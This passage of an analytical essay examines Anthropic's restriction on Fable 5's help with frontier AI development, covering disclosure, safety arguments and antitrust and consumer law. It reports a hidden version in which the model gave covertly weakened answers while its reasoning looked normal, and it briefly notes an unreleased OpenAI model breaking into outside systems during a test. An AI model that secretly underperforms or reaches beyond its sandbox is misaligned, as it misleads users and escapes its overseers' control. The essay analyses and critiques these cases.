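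The other concern was that the measure might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, both by hand and with automated interviewers. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. The model preferred the visible version that replaced the hidden one, but it still has some concerns. Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve these fully, but says it is working towards an arrangement that Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

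These findings are hard to weigh because the account gives no measurements, sample sizes or interview transcripts. "Apparent distress" describes behaviour and internal activity that resemble distress, but neither establishes that the model feels anything. Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports and often asks Anthropic to check them against its internal states. Its preference for the visible safeguard may also come less from any effect the safeguard has on it than from its training on a document that condemns watered-down answers.

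The prototypes matter even to someone who thinks a model can't suffer. The people the measure was meant to slow down would have noticed if it made the model fail repeatedly. Anthropic could hide the weakening only by leaving the model's reasoning looking normal, but that also makes the weakening hardest for a wrongly flagged user to detect.

### How much to disclose

A developer can disclose that a restriction exists, that it acted on a particular request, and how it works. These disclosures differ in how useful they are to honest users and to attackers.

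| What the developer discloses | Value to an honest user | Value to an attacker | Fable 5 at launch | Fable models now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction exists | Can choose another model or plan around it | A warning that there is something to test for | In the system card, but not in the launch announcement | On the help page |
| It acted on this request | Can reword, appeal, or mark the result as affected | A yes-or-no answer to each attempt | No | Yes |
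| How it works | Outsiders can judge its scope and accuracy | Help with designing an evasion | Example methods and a traffic estimate | Categories and example tasks |

At launch, Anthropic disclosed more about the restriction in general than about individual requests. Willison's readers could learn that it might involve steering vectors, but not whether it had affected the answer they were reading. Users now see each fallback, but neither the revised card nor the help page gives a traffic estimate for this category, so outsiders now know less about how often the restriction is applied.

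Affected users most need to be told each time an intervention occurs, and other businesses give this kind of notice without exposing their methods. A bank tells a customer that it has declined a card payment, but doesn't publish the rules it uses to detect fraud. Anthropic follows the same pattern with its classifiers, keeping their detailed rules and thresholds private. It has also said it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by using "a range of account trust signals", without listing them. Two people could therefore send the same request and be treated differently, and the notice would not explain why.

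The notice doesn't always reach the person reading the answer. On the API, only the customer's software receives it, and the company can show its users only the text. When the API sends later requests in a conversation straight to the substitute model, the responses lack the usual marker of a handover, so the software has to check the model's name or the usage record. A programmer who overlooks this could accidentally leave users unaware that an answer was weakened.

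If immediate notice does make a safeguard too easy to probe, a developer could delay the notice. An organisation might receive a list of affected requests after 30 days, which would let researchers discard spoiled results and dispute mistakes. An attacker could still test many variants at once and wait for the list, but the developer might have changed the classifier by then. The delay would also hurt anyone who had already built something on a weakened answer, and wrongly flagged users would get no help when they needed it.

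Publishing a regular count of interventions would carry much less risk, because a total for all users doesn't show whether a particular wording gets past the restriction. Anthropic was willing to publish such an estimate when the measure was hidden.

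## Is withholding help from rival developers a safety measure?

A visible fallback tells a rival's engineers that they are getting weaker help, but they still get weaker help. Anthropic says this reduces the risk from AI. It has published only parts of the argument, and a complete version needs five premises:

1. Claude noticeably speeds up the development of powerful AI.
2. Some rival developers lack safeguards comparable to Anthropic's.
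3. Speeding up those developers raises the overall risk.
4. The restriction slows them down.
5. Anthropic's own use of the model doesn't cancel the gain.

If one of these is false, the restriction might still be good for Anthropic's business, but this argument wouldn't justify it as a safety measure.

### How much Claude adds to AI research

In Section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists ways its work might speed up other developers. They could train on Claude's outputs, study the models, or learn from leaked secrets. Anthropic's success could also attract investment to the whole industry and increase the supply of computing power. The list doesn't specifically mention a rival's engineers asking Claude to help write their training code, which is what the June restriction targets. Anthropic connected such help to faster AI development in the original system card, where it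 cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" in a passage that Interconnects quotes. The card's revised introduction omits the phrase.

The evidence for this justification is better, at least for engineering, than Willison's description of it as "pretty science-fiction" suggests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and Mythos 5 made it almost seventy times faster on average. Mythos 5 also beat the top human thresholds on every task in the same set of tests except one, which involved writing a compiler.

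All of these tasks have a clear score and quick feedback, and the model is weaker on tasks that lack them. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff, and the largest group of problems, 41 cases, was guesses that the model had stated as facts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

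A model can speed up research long before it can do the research alone. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. But Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall progress.

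The two estimates are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. When a share f of the work goes four times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/4)

This reaches 2 only when f is two-thirds. The rest might include waiting for experiments to run and deciding which are worth running. The fourfold figure may also be too high. Anthropic itself thinks the true effect was somewhat lower, and METR suspects staff overestimated it.

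METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. In its May 2026 review of the February report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully. The review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR's agreement that the risk is very low doesn't extend to Mythos-class models.

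Later findings point to more acceleration. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still saw no doubling in its pace of progress but was less confident of this than before. Anthropic published METR's finding that its September model, Mythos 5.1, did much better than Fable 5 or Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably, although it remained below expert level on tasks that depend on judgement.

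The first premise therefore holds in a moderate form. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic judged the model too weak to cross its threshold for automated research but still restricted rivals' use of it. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a model crosses the threshold only if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate progress. A model that let a rival work 1.5 times as fast would fall well below the threshold, but the speedup could still be a concern.

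### Which rivals the restriction affects

Anthropic worries about developers without "commensurate safeguards", but Section 6.1 doesn't define the term. Developers of open-weight models most clearly lack such safeguards, since they can't make anyone keep a classifier running. OpenAI is harder to judge. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's own record is mixed. The gap in its biology classifiers that The Next Web described lasted eleven months and was still open when Anthropic published its concern about other developers' safeguards.

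Some rivals are plausibly less careful than Anthropic, but a classifier detects the subject of a request, not the safeguards of the company that sent it. A careful developer who asks about distributed training gets the weaker model, while a reckless one who asks for help with an ordinary database gets the full model, even if that database supports the same kind of training run.

How much this matters depends on who sends the flagged requests. Suppose a fifth of the affected organisations have poor safeguards. The restriction then improves safety overall only if slowing a careless developer does more than four times as much good as slowing a careful one does harm. Anthropic could make a net benefit more likely by checking who is asking, but the verification programmes it has announced cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not frontier LLM development.

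### Whether faster rivals make AI more dangerous

Anthropic wrote in February that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. It gives three reasons on each side in a footnote to Section 6.1. These reasons concern acceleration in general. The restriction slows only other developers, so several of them have different implications here.

| Anthropic's reason | Effect of faster development on risk | What changes if only rivals slow down |
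|---|---|---|
| Researchers get less time with models that are worth studying but not yet dangerous | Raises it | Little, because the leading models arrive just as fast |
| Developers have fewer chances to improve safeguards before AI becomes very powerful | Raises it | Rivals get more time, but Anthropic doesn't |
| The world has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it | Raises it | Little for the first very powerful system, more for later ones |
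| Democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states | Lowers it | The lead grows if the slowed rivals are in authoritarian states |
| Advanced AI is more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks less prone to produce dangerous goals | Lowers it | Rivals have longer to move to riskier methods |
| Advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is extremely plentiful | Lowers it | Slower software work lets hardware pile up, while slower chip design does the opposite |

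The fourth row is the best case for a selective restriction, but it supports targeting particular countries better than targeting a subject. Mowshowitz reported that foreign adversaries were the main target, yet the classifier also slows a start-up in California or a university in Germany.

Competition between developers is another concern. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under such a rule, a careless company that moves faster can also lower the standards of a more careful one. Anthropic's releases can have this effect too, since each new Claude model puts pressure on other developers.

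By June, Anthropic had become more favourable to slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a post in which Anthropic said an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". In the post, which Scientific American dates to 4 June, Anthropic also said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Five days later it released Fable 5 and restricted how other frontier developers could use it. The June post makes the third premise easier to accept, but Anthropic was describing a slowdown at the frontier, where it also works. In the Fable 5 card, it still said it was uncertain how severe the risks of acceleration were.

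### How much the restriction slows anyone

Anthropic has described the restriction as narrow, with no effect on the vast majority of AI development. The narrower it is, the less it can slow a rival. Suppose a rival's engineers work 1.5 times as fast with Fable as without AI, and that the restricted tasks make up a tenth of their work. On those tasks the substitute model gives them a speed-up of only 1.25. A project that would take 30 months without AI takes 20 months with unrestricted Fable. With the restriction it takes

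30 × (0.9/1.5 + 0.1/1.25) = 20.4 months

The delay is about 12 days. If the restricted tasks made up half of the work, it would be two months.

These figures are invented, but Anthropic has measured the quality of the substitute. After Anthropic made the restriction visible, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which averaged a speed-up of about 33 times on the test of training code, less than half of what Mythos 5 achieved. Opus 4.8 did badly mainly because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to the best of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which averaged about 51 times. An engineer who kept asking for more could therefore probably recover part of the difference.

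The handicap has since shrunk, because flagged requests now go to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic published results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model looks for the causes of real problems that the company's engineers had solved. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 and slightly higher than Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's composite index of ability, Opus 5 scored 160.7, Mythos 5 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 162.0, with widely overlapping margins of error. Anthropic's impression is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, and neither CoBench nor the index tests chip design. Still, a rival whose request to Fable 5 gets flagged may lose nothing. It can also go straight to Opus 5, which doesn't have the restriction.

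Rivals can also use other companies' models. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so the restriction probably affects Anthropic's closest competitors least. The access programmes these two companies offer lift limits on cybersecurity and biology, but none has a tier for frontier LLM development. This suggests that neither company restricts that subject, although a company could do so without offering exemptions or announcing it. The contractual ban is more common than this kind of restriction.

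A restriction can speed up the developers it is supposed to slow. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized" his peers who build open models, and he argued that people need models they can trust, modify and control. If the restriction moves talent and money towards open-weight models, there will be more systems whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Anthropic's own use of the model

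Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research. Goldman reported that Howard called this the opposite of the safe path, because the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

The earlier example shows what he means. Suppose the rival would need 30 months of unaided work to build a very powerful system and Anthropic would need 24. Working 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic finishes in 16 months with or without the restriction. The rival finishes in 20 months without it and 20.4 with it. The restriction therefore delays the second such system by 12 days without delaying the first, and it increases Anthropic's lead from 4 months to 4.4.

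Anthropic could use that lead to improve safety by delaying its own system by 12 days. It would then be as far ahead as before, and everyone would have longer to prepare. The restriction would slow the whole field, and the fifth premise would be true. The premise is false if Anthropic uses the extra lead to move further ahead.

Anthropic's disclosures point mostly to a competitive barrier. The company "is not slowing development broadly", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It doesn't plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos. Keeping it internal prevents misuse by customers and copying by rivals, but Anthropic can still use it for research. *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault in about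 two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. An engineer at another company who asked Fable to repair its training infrastructure might get a fallback notice instead.

The company's defence is that its place at the frontier benefits everyone. It says in the February report that it develops safety practices, makes them cheap enough for others to adopt, and can inform governments with a credibility it would otherwise lack. It also writes that it does not see its position as something to preserve no matter what. Other developers have adopted some of its methods, which gives the argument some support. But any leading company that believed in its own good intentions could make the same argument, and a rival that fell behind would lose the same opportunities to do good. OpenAI's August pause shows that a developer can limit its own training when it thinks the danger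 is serious enough, although that pause followed an incident and covered one run.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the first danger on Anthropic's February list, and the one the company most wanted to make progress against. Anthropic said that training on Claude's outputs violates its terms and that it works to prevent the practice. It has accused Chinese developers in particular of the practice.

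A distilled model can lose the original's safeguards because it learns from the original's answers, while the classifiers and account checks stay on Anthropic's servers. It learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and someone collecting answers to build a capable model has a strong reason to remove them. Some of Claude's caution may survive in its ordinary answers, such as warnings in advice about medicines. This is much weaker protection than the original had, and if the new developer publishes the weights, anyone can train that caution away.

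Lambert doubts the accusations, or at least how much the public can conclude from them. He finds that Anthropic has disclosed too few facts for its claims to be fully believable, and has not explained why it can't stop the copying. He guesses that reasoning models tend to reveal their reasoning traces (the working behind their answers), that these traces are unusually good training material, and that fully preventing their disclosure would make a model much less intelligent. If he is right, a developer could protect itself better only by selling a worse product. A developer that kept selling the better one would be accepting some copying for commercial reasons, which would be hard to reconcile with treating the copying as a grave danger. Lambert also has little sympathy for Anthropic if the Chinese companies are just paying for answers and using the product as intended, even though the contract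 forbids it.

The distillation classifier nevertheless fits its purpose better than the restriction on frontier LLM development, because it targets the copying through which Claude's abilities leave Anthropic's control. Someone who collects millions of answers may be able to reproduce much of the model, whereas an engineer who asks how to split a training run across chips gets only an answer to that question. Both restrictions also protect Anthropic's investment, and a commercial motive is at least as plausible for the distillation classifier, because copying a model costs far less than developing one.

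### Motive and concentration of power

The critics had an obvious reason to suspect Anthropic. Goldman noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, when a lasting lead over its rivals would be especially valuable. But the timing is weak evidence, because a company always has some reason to want fewer competitors.

Dean Ball was more concerned about the policy's effect on other people's beliefs. He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he is right, the restriction could reduce safety even if Anthropic meant well, because the public and politicians may be less willing to accept later safeguards, including those against biological weapons.

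Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, objected to concentrating these abilities, whatever the reason. He thought it would slow science and technology and leave humanity worse off. Lambert considers the researchers who study and spread AI outside a few large laboratories crucial to keeping it safe, and they are among the people the restriction affects.

Anthropic's own warnings give these critics some support. In February the company warned that automated research, even under human control, "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". A company that uses its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else's use of it adds to that danger. But spreading the ability widely increases the risk of accidents. If each developer of very powerful AI has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of five will cause one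 is about 10%. People who mainly fear accidents will therefore prefer fewer developers than people who mainly fear the abuse of power. Much of the dispute over the restriction stems from this disagreement, which better classifiers won't settle.

Mowshowitz doesn't think a commercial motive would discredit the measure. He considers it reasonable, legally and otherwise, for Anthropic to keep its product from being used to create competing ones. A carmaker doesn't have to supply its best engine to a competitor, but its refusal isn't a road safety measure. Mowshowitz also counted the "aggressively" safety-based framing among the things that had damaged trust in Anthropic. A company may protect its position, but if it asks people to be patient with a restriction because it is a safety measure, it should expect them to check whether it is one.

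### Six tests

Outsiders can't observe Anthropic's motives, which may well have been both safety and competitive advantage, but they can check whether the restriction has the features that the safety argument requires. The first and third premises require a stated threat, and the fourth requires a scope that fits that threat. The second premise concerns only rivals with poor safeguards, so rivals whose safeguards are as good as the developer's should be exempt. The fifth requires the developer to accept comparable limits on its own use. The restriction also needs outside review, because the developer gains from a favourable judgement, and a condition for ending it, because any of the premises can stop being true.

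The tests are not equally informative. Almost any company would state a threat, whatever its motive, because doing so costs nothing. Exempting a rival gives up part of the commercial advantage. Suppose that 60% of companies acting for safety would offer such an exemption, but only 10% of those acting to protect their market. For someone who starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, an exemption raises the probability of a safety motive to 86%:

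0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

The absence of one lowers it to 31%:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%

The lack of an exemption for rivals is a reason for suspicion but far from proof. A company acting for safety might offer none because it hasn't found a reliable way to check them.

| Test | Anthropic's restriction in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat | Anthropic published the concern four months before the restriction, but was unsure how serious it was | Mostly passes |
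| Fitting scope | The subjects are narrow, but the classifier ignores the asker's safeguards, and Opus 5 remains open to everyone | Partly passes |
| Exemption for equally careful rivals | Anthropic has announced none | Fails |
| Comparable limits on its own use | Anthropic uses its models heavily for AI research, including ones it hasn't released | Fails |
| Outside review | METR examined the evidence on automated research, but its published findings don't assess the restriction | Partly passes |
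| Ending condition | Anthropic promised more precise detection in the system card, but named no condition for lifting the restriction | Fails |

The restriction does best on the tests that take little effort to pass and worst on those that take a lot. Much the same results would come from a company that only wanted to hold back competitors or from one that was sincerely worried and in a hurry. Anthropic was in a hurry in June, but it has since had six months and has released more models with the restriction.

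Anthropic could do better without giving up the restriction. It already publishes recommendations for the whole industry, including protections for developers whose models are useful for biological weapons. It could extend these to frontier LLM development and let a body such as METR decide which companies meet them. Rivals that passed would get unrestricted Fable, and Anthropic would not have to judge its own competitors. Verification takes time, and a rival could lower its standards afterwards, but Anthropic handles both problems in its cybersecurity programme, where members must apply and lose access if they break the rules.

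Limits on Anthropic's own use of its models are harder to design, because the company can hardly study the models' safety without using them for research. It could exempt safety work from the limits and commit to using a fixed part of any lead over rivals for testing before the next large training run. An outside reviewer could check the company's records to see whether it kept that commitment.

The easiest addition would be a condition for ending the restriction. Anthropic could promise to lift the restriction on a model once anyone can get equally good help with AI research from an unrestricted one. Based on the CoBench results, Fable 5 would have met that condition when Anthropic released Opus 5.

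## Could a restriction on rivals break competition or consumer law?

A restriction that works poorly as a safety measure may still be lawful. Competition law lets most companies refuse to deal with a rival for selfish reasons, and legality under consumer law depends mostly on whether the seller misled the buyer. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known lawsuit, formal complaint or official inquiry about Anthropic's restriction on frontier LLM development, so older cases are the best guide to how a court would treat it.

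### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid customers to build rivals with their models, but the scope of the bans differs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid a business to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid any use of the service to develop models that compete with it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are narrower, covering only the use of output to develop competing models. A start-up that used ChatGPT to write an app around someone else's open-weight model would probably not break OpenAI's rule, but using Claude for the same work could break Anthropic's.

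Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which applied to individuals when Fable 5 came out, has the broadest wording. Its ban on competing products includes using Claude to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that covers a student who uses Claude to train a program that sorts photographs of birds. A court might well limit it to models that compete with Claude.

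Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban on the help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model*. Models trained on Claude's answers may lack its safety controls, and customers who train competing models are using Anthropic's "infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". The second reason is evidence of a commercial motive, so internal emails wouldn't be needed to show one.

The contract is a weak deterrent. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can normally recover lost profits, and damages can't exceed the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. A rival that spent $200,000 on Claude and saved $5 million in development costs would risk about $200,000 in damages, plus a court order to stop. An OpenAI agreement for US federal buyers lets the company claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its ban, but the total is still capped unless the customer acted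 deliberately or with gross negligence.

### How a technical block differs from a ban

To enforce the ban, Anthropic has to find out what a customer is building. It can suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be in breach, but it must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and the customer can take the dispute to arbitration. A classifier acts before anyone has shown a breach, and it is triggered by the topic of a request instead of the customer's business. According to The Next Web (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running trained models on chips). Studying how fast chips run models isn't obviously the same as building a competitor to Claude.

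Whether a restriction is a contractual ban or a technical block also affects which law applies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A ban in a customer's contract is an agreement, so someone could challenge it under section 1. Courts would weigh its harm against its benefits and usually expect proof of market power. A technical block is Anthropic's own act, so it falls under section 2, which covers monopolisation. It is almost impossible for a company with little market power to break section 2. EU law has a similar division between Article 101, on agreements, and Article 102, on dominant companies.

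### One company's refusal under US law

A company breaks section 2 if it has monopoly power (the power to control prices or exclude competition) and gains or keeps it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Courts usually start with market share. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% doubtful and 33% certainly too little. Courts today rarely find monopoly power below 50%.

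Even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then offered the smaller company a share of the revenue so low that the joint ticket ended, and it refused to sell lift passes to its rival even at the full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. It had given up short-run sales and goodwill to hurt its competitor, and it had not persuaded the jury that it had a legitimate business reason.

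The Court read that exception narrowly in *Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to give rival phone companies access to its network, and the plaintiff alleged that Verizon had handled rivals' orders badly to drive away their customers. Like the first version of the Fable 5 measure, the alleged conduct was poor service rather than an open refusal. The Court still rejected the antitrust claim. It described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of section 2, and warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and turn judges into central planners who set prices and terms.

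Anthropic is based in California, where the federal appeals court set out the exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The exception requires that the company ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, that its only conceivable purpose in doing so was to sacrifice short-term profit for the long-term gain of excluding competitors, and that it already sells the product to similar customers.

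A rival could satisfy the last requirement, since Anthropic sells Fable to the public. The course of dealing is doubtful, because earlier Claude models helped with training pipelines but Fable 5 had the restriction from launch. The purpose requirement is the hardest to meet. Anthropic can cite safety and its wish not to help others copy what it invested in, a reason US courts accept more readily than the public might. The hidden version makes a sacrifice of profit harder to show, because Anthropic kept charging for the answers it weakened.

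A case against Facebook also favours Anthropic. Facebook let outside developers connect their apps to its platform on condition that they didn't use it to duplicate Facebook's core products. A group of states challenged this policy, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that they had no valid antitrust claim.

Rivals could also object to the secrecy itself, an argument that doesn't depend on a duty to help them. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the same court found that Microsoft had deceived software developers who used its tools for the Java programming language. They thought their programs would run on any system, but the programs would run properly only on Windows. The court treated this deception as unlawful protection of a monopoly. An engineer who relied on a weakened answer from Fable 5 could make a similar complaint. But Microsoft had more than 90%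 of its market, whereas Anthropic's share is unknown, and Anthropic had disclosed the measure in its system card. The argument barely applies to the visible version.

### When several developers act together

Anthropic's restriction would slow rivals far more if OpenAI and Google adopted it too, since rivals can currently go to them for help. But if the three companies adopted it by agreement, they would lose the freedom that *Trinko* gives a single company. Courts are much more suspicious when competitors jointly decide whom to supply or how hard to compete, and a plaintiff doesn't have to show that any of them is a monopolist. Similar contract terms at the three companies don't prove an agreement, because each has its own reason to want them.

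Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. They can still defend a rule by showing that it makes a market work better, for example by giving buyers reliable information.

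That ruling matters to a lawsuit over a different kind of restraint. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and want an injunction and triple damages. They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they wouldn't have to if the court follows the *Engineers* case.

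The plaintiffs' evidence is public. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they trace most of the coordination to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and the heads of the other companies responded favourably. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company didn't need to wait for one. Stan adds that OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

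The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement to slow down, since executives may share an opinion or discuss safety without agreeing to act together. They may also struggle to stay in court as a group, because OpenAI's consumer terms require individual arbitration and forbid class actions unless a customer opted out in time. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, which would be the safest legal route to a common restriction.

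The suit concerns the pace of the companies' own models, not the help they give rivals, but it bears on any plan for developers to decide jointly which competitors are careful enough to receive unrestricted models. An independent assessor would lower the risk if the developers couldn't control its decisions. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit buyers, but only when the process prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

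### Dominance and safety in EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. A company with a 50% market share is normally presumed dominant, so EU law can apply to companies that US law would not cover. A dominant company can defend its conduct as objectively justified, but it must show that the conduct was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

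Hilti, a nail gun maker with roughly 70% to 80% of the market, used several methods to keep customers from buying other companies' nails, including refusing to sell them cartridges unless they also bought its nails. It argued that the rival nails were dangerous in its guns. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence in 1991. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not taken its concerns to those authorities at the time. The court said it was not a dominant company's task to eliminate, on its own initiative, products it considered dangerous.

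Anthropic's stated reason looks uncomfortably similar to Hilti's, because it also concerns the danger of other companies' products. The EU also has a relevant law, the AI Act, which imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic could answer that Hilti was trying to push finished products off the market, whereas Anthropic only declines to help make them. It could add that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a regulator might act too late. These distinctions are fair, but Anthropic would bear the burden of proof, and a classifier that doesn't account for a customer's safeguards would be hard to defend as proportionate.

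A court would first have to find that the refusal was abusive. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a rival refused access to a dominant company's facility generally has to show that it can't do business without it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this rule in the Android Auto case in February 2025. Enel X, an Italian company, had an app for finding and booking charging stations and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, citing security and the work of building a template for such apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million.

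The Court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, not only for its own business, refusing a rival access can be abusive even if the rival could survive without it. It is enough that access would make the rival's product more attractive and that the refusal could harm competition. Google could justify refusing if the app would endanger the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or if making the app work with the platform was technically impossible. Otherwise, Google had to build the template within a reasonable time, though it could ask for an appropriate payment.

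A rival would argue that the Claude API is such a platform. Anthropic would reply, citing its contracts, that it opened the API to businesses but never for building competing models. The judgment doesn't settle whether a dominant company can narrow its duty in that way. The security exception also fits Anthropic's case poorly, because a rival's question about distributed training doesn't endanger Claude or its other users.

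The visible version is easier to defend because customers can seek help elsewhere. The hidden version would probably fail a proportionality test, since Anthropic replaced it within days with a visible measure that had the same aim.

### Paying for an answer that the seller has weakened

Consumer law fits a hidden restriction better than competition law does, because a buyer doesn't have to show that Anthropic has market power. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

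A complaint would most likely target Anthropic's launch announcement, which left out the hidden measure and described Fable 5's performance as equal to Mythos 5's whenever no fallback occurred. The omission was immaterial to most buyers because they would never ask the model about training pipelines, but the missing information could determine which model an AI developer uses.

Anthropic's obvious defence is that it disclosed the measure in the system card the same day. But a true disclosure isn't always enough under American law. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed people cheques for $3.50, and anyone who cashed one signed up for paid internet service. The small print explained this, but the federal appeals court for California still found the mailing deceptive because of the overall impression it gave. In 2009 the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deception over software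 that tracked people's online activity. Sears had described the full extent of the tracking, but only deep in a long licence agreement. Sears settled, so no court ruled on whether that was enough.

Anthropic has a respectable defence to the charge of hiding the policy. A passage in a 319-page document is easy to miss, but this one was in the system card's introduction, AI developers are more likely than shoppers to read such a document, and critics found the passage within hours. The defence is weaker for individual answers, because even a customer who had read every page couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

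Mobile phone companies have faced similar complaints. The FTC sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" data plans and then slowing heavy users' connections without telling them clearly enough, and AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. Apple slowed some older iPhones to stop worn batteries from shutting them down. French authorities concluded in 2020 that Apple should have told owners beforehand, and Apple paid a €25 million fine. Apple's technical reason was sensible but didn't excuse its failure to tell owners, so a sincere safety reason might not excuse Anthropic for failing to tell users.

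Anthropic's contracts give it some protection. In its consumer terms, Anthropic reserves the right to change the service without notice and provides it "as is". Such general wording makes a claim for breach of contract harder, but it doesn't usually cure a specific misleading impression. OpenAI promises its federal customers notice of any update that materially reduces what the service can do, and a warranty that the service will match its documentation. Anthropic's commercial terms contain neither promise.

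Private claims would be small. Hidden weakening can have lasted only about three days, from the release to the export controls. A company that spent $1,000 a day and had 30% of its requests weakened would have paid

3 × $1,000 × 0.30 = $900

for the affected answers, and they weren't worthless. The larger loss might be a failed training run, but Anthropic's commercial terms exclude such indirect losses and require each business to bring its claim alone in arbitration. A regulator could act for everyone, though Anthropic has already stopped the practice.

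The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers traders who hide material information or provide it unclearly or at the wrong time. It protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so a hobbyist could rely on it but an engineer at a rival company could not.

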